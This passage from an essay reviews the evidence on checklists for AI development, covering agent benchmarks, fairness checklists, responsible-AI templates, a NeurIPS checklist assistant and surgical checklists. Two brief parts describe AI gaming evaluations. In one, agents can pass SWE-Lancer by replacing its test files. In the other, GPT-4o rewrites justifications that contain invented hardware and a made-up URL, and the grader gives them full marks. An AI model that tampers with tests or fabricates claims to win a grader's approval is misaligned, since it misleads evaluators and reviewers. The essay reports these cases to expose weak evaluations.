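| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Tests miss some incorrect fixes | About 2% too high |

The OSWorld figure is probably too large. Changes to websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks (28%), so an agent would lose 28 points only if it could have solved all 13. Small errors can still matter. Correcting SWE-bench Verified would change 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard, according to the paper's introduction, although the paper's appendix gives 41%.

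The number of items a benchmark satisfies is a poor guide to how wrong its scores are. In the paper's detailed results, SWE-Lancer satisfies eight of the ten items on task validity and WebArena only four. Yet SWE-Lancer can give full marks to an agent that did no work, because the password on its test files doesn't stop an agent from replacing them. Since one fault like this can invalidate a benchmark's scores, benchmark designers would do better to make a few of the items mandatory.

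CVE-Bench provides the most direct evidence that the checklist can improve a benchmark, because Zhu and colleagues repaired it and measured the difference. Its faults had made models look more dangerous than they were. In one kind of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, so a delay shows that the guess is right. CVE-Bench counted the attack as successful if the pause command appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. Fixing this removed the overestimate of 32.5 points. Fixing another fault, which gave agents a shortcut to a server they were supposed to reach through the website, lowered success rates by 10%.

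Re-scoring of this kind can prove that a fault is real, since anyone can run the agent that does nothing, but it can't show that designers who follow the checklist will build better benchmarks. Zhu also led the team that built CVE-Bench, and so knew where to look for its faults. Some checklist items come from faults in the same benchmarks that the checklist was then used to assess, including two items that τ-bench failed. A better test would be to give the checklist to some designers who had no part in writing it, withhold it from others, and pay a third group to look for faults in both groups' benchmarks.

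### What practitioners expect

Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a fairness checklist, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They started with 14 interviews, drafted the checklist, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. The final version covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch.

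At these companies, fairness mostly depended on individuals who cared about it and happened to notice a problem. One called themselves an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. The practitioners thought a checklist would help by making it part of the job to raise concerns. They wanted it to fit the points where their teams already paused, include examples, and let each team adapt it. They also wanted support from senior managers, because teams drop tasks outside the official process first when time is short.

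They expected box-ticking if a company presented the checklist as a compliance matter. One compared it to security checklists, saying that people had completed those and then wrongly assumed their software was secure. They also expected teams to game any item with a numerical target, especially where product managers were rewarded for appearing to have done the right thing.

These wishes and fears conflict. Several participants wanted fairness included in the metrics companies use to judge their teams, and one imagined a quarterly report to a vice president that rated each product manager green, yellow or red. Such a report would get managers' attention, but it would also give them a good reason to seek a green rating even if their products were unfair.

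To prevent gaming, Madaio and colleagues left out numerical thresholds and used items that ask teams to "scrutinize" their plans or define their own fairness criteria. These items make another kind of gaming easier, because a team can tick the box for scrutiny after a five-minute conversation and leave no evidence that the conversation was inadequate.

Interviews and workshops are a good way to learn why people might resist a checklist or what would make it easier to use. But these participants were predicting how they and their colleagues would behave, and the study did not follow any team using the finished checklist on a product. People who volunteer for a fairness workshop also probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. A follow-up paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, looked at how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their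 own work, since a general one may not be specific enough to use.

### Watching people at work

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues studied an organisation that already had templates, training and a team to promote responsible AI. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and also interviewed staff.

Most data scientists at this organisation took little notice of the templates. One filled in only the data sources section of a system design template, because she needed it for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Responsible AI came up just once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance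 team attended.

This is better evidence of box-ticking than a prediction in a workshop. However, it comes from a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they couldn't record the meetings. They also can't say whether any product would have been safer if the data scientists had completed every section carefully.

Survey results are more positive. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, about 80% of survey respondents reported at least one responsible AI practice. Fewer than half reported even the most common ones, which were protecting data privacy (46.9%) and taking a training course (42.6%). A manager who had attended one course and changed nothing afterwards would count towards the 80%. The team that completed its templates for its clients could also have truthfully reported using them.

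Nahar and colleagues thought the main problem, more than the templates, was that the data scientists didn't believe responsible AI had anything to do with their work. So they had an AI system write short stories about how a particular product might cause harm, designed to be surprising, severe and relevant to the reader's work. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it, until the lift traps a disabled employee inside.

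A controlled study tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Participants who read them spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm. This is good evidence that the way a company introduces an exercise affects how much effort people put into it. But the study didn't measure whether people went on to prevent more harms, and a longer list may contain more far-fetched ones. A story designed to shock may also draw attention away from dull but common failures, and it may become less effective when used in repeated product reviews.

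Lee and colleagues tried to discourage box-ticking by asking for evidence with each answer. When they tested an early version of their question bank on eight AI projects in 2023, an assessor also interviewed members of each team for an hour or more, using selected questions. In an interview, an assessor can ask a follow-up question when an answer lacks detail. But they didn't compare these teams with teams that answered the questions without an assessor, so the trial doesn't show how much difference the assessor made.

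The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, provides a chance to study this on a larger scale. It gives public-sector teams questions about nine categories of risk, from finance to security, and a workbook for recording the risks they find. Some questions, such as how the developers trained the model, require a description. Others need only a yes or no on whether the team has "considered" something, and a busy team can quickly answer yes to them all.

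The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two numbers. A catastrophe with a probability below 5% scores 1 × 5, and a negligible problem that is almost certain to happen scores 5 × 1, so both get 5. The guidance lets teams add weights, but a team that uses the workbook without them could treat these two risks as equally urgent.

The UK Government also encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the officials who run the toolkit. Researchers could compare these logs with the problems that later occurred to see whether teams had listed those problems beforehand, and whether they had changed anything as a result or only recorded a score.

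### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist of 15 questions to every paper. The questions include whether the paper reports error bars, describes the computers used, and discusses its limitations. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer.

Before the 2024 deadline, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant built on GPT-4, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). The assistant read the paper and the completed checklist, commented on each answer, and marked each answer as fine or in need of improvement. Only the authors saw the results. They made 234 submissions to the assistant, some of which were second submissions of the same paper.

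Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to make changes, although their enthusiasm had fallen since they signed up. Of 52 written comments about problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about the assistant being too strict. The complaints about strictness seem fair, because every author was advised to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, and more than half were advised to improve 12 or more. Warnings this common don't help much in finding the papers with real problems.

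Authors mostly described changes to their checklist answers. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications for the answers and only six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Two authors planned to correct a wrong answer. Fuller justifications can help a reviewer find the right page, but they don't change the research.

The resubmissions show a similar pattern. Authors sent 40 papers through the assistant a second time, and in 39 cases they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Authors had changed an answer in 22 cases, sometimes from "no" to "yes" on the question about error bars. Goldberg and colleagues analysed the checklists and did not track every change to the papers, so an author who changed that answer may or may not have added error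 bars.

| What the author changed on a question | Assistant's verdict improved | Verdict got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the answer nor the justification | 7% | 12% |
| The justification | 13% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% |

Some of the assistant's verdicts responded to the changes, but most stayed the same whatever the author did. In the first row, where the author left the relevant part of the checklist alone, some verdicts still changed, either because the paper had been edited or because the assistant was inconsistent.

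Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could get better verdicts without changing their papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, with three attempts per paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. One described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and another included an invented web address for the code. The assistant gave these full marks, although it had the paper and could have checked the hardware.

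Both models are now old, and a current one would probably catch such crude fabrications. A program could also check whether a web address works. But authors have access to better models too, and a plausible false statement about how many times they ran an experiment would be much harder to detect. Authors have little reason to lie to an assistant that only advises them, but they would have a strong reason if a conference used it to decide which papers to reject.

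The trial had no control group, and the authors who took part were volunteers. Goldberg and colleagues therefore don't claim that the assistant caused the improvements, and they recommend a randomised trial. NeurIPS would be a good place for one, because it receives thousands of papers a year. The organisers could offer the assistant to a random half of the authors who wanted it. Reviewers who didn't know which authors had been offered it could then check whether each paper's methods were complete and its claims justified. Counting completed answers would not be enough, because the assistant encourages authors to write longer ones.

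### What happened in surgery

Hospitals have better evidence about checklists because they count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, and the team goes through them aloud at three points in an operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported the results of adopting it at eight hospitals around the world. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required them to report publicly on their use of a checklist.

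| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The small changes in Ontario could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The checklist may have helped a little, but it did not come close to halving deaths, which was the result in the earlier study.

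Both studies compared hospitals with themselves before and after, so their results have several possible explanations. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, and their staff knew that researchers were watching, so other changes may have saved some of the lives. Urbach and colleagues looked at only the three months before and the three months after each Ontario hospital adopted the checklist, and these hospitals had less room to improve. They also reported almost universal use of the checklist, but the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. Madaio and colleagues cite a review that found surgical checklists worked better when staff had helped to design and introduce them.

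Medical checklists are only partly comparable to AI checklists. A nurse can confirm in seconds that a patient has had antibiotics, and everyone agrees on what that means, but nobody can confirm as quickly that a team has chosen the right definition of fairness or thought of every way to misuse a model. Madaio and colleagues suggest structural engineering as a closer match, because its checklists make sure that the right people have met to discuss the risks, including ones they can't list in advance. They found little research on whether those checklists work.

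Surgeons also gain little from a false tick, whereas a company may be able to use one to release a product sooner. Even 216,000 operations were too few to settle whether the checklist had a small effect on deaths. A developer that releases a dozen models a year will never have enough releases to learn this way whether its checklist prevents rare disasters. It could still test whether the checklist helps its staff find faults, by planting faults in a system and giving the checklist to only half of the teams that look for them.
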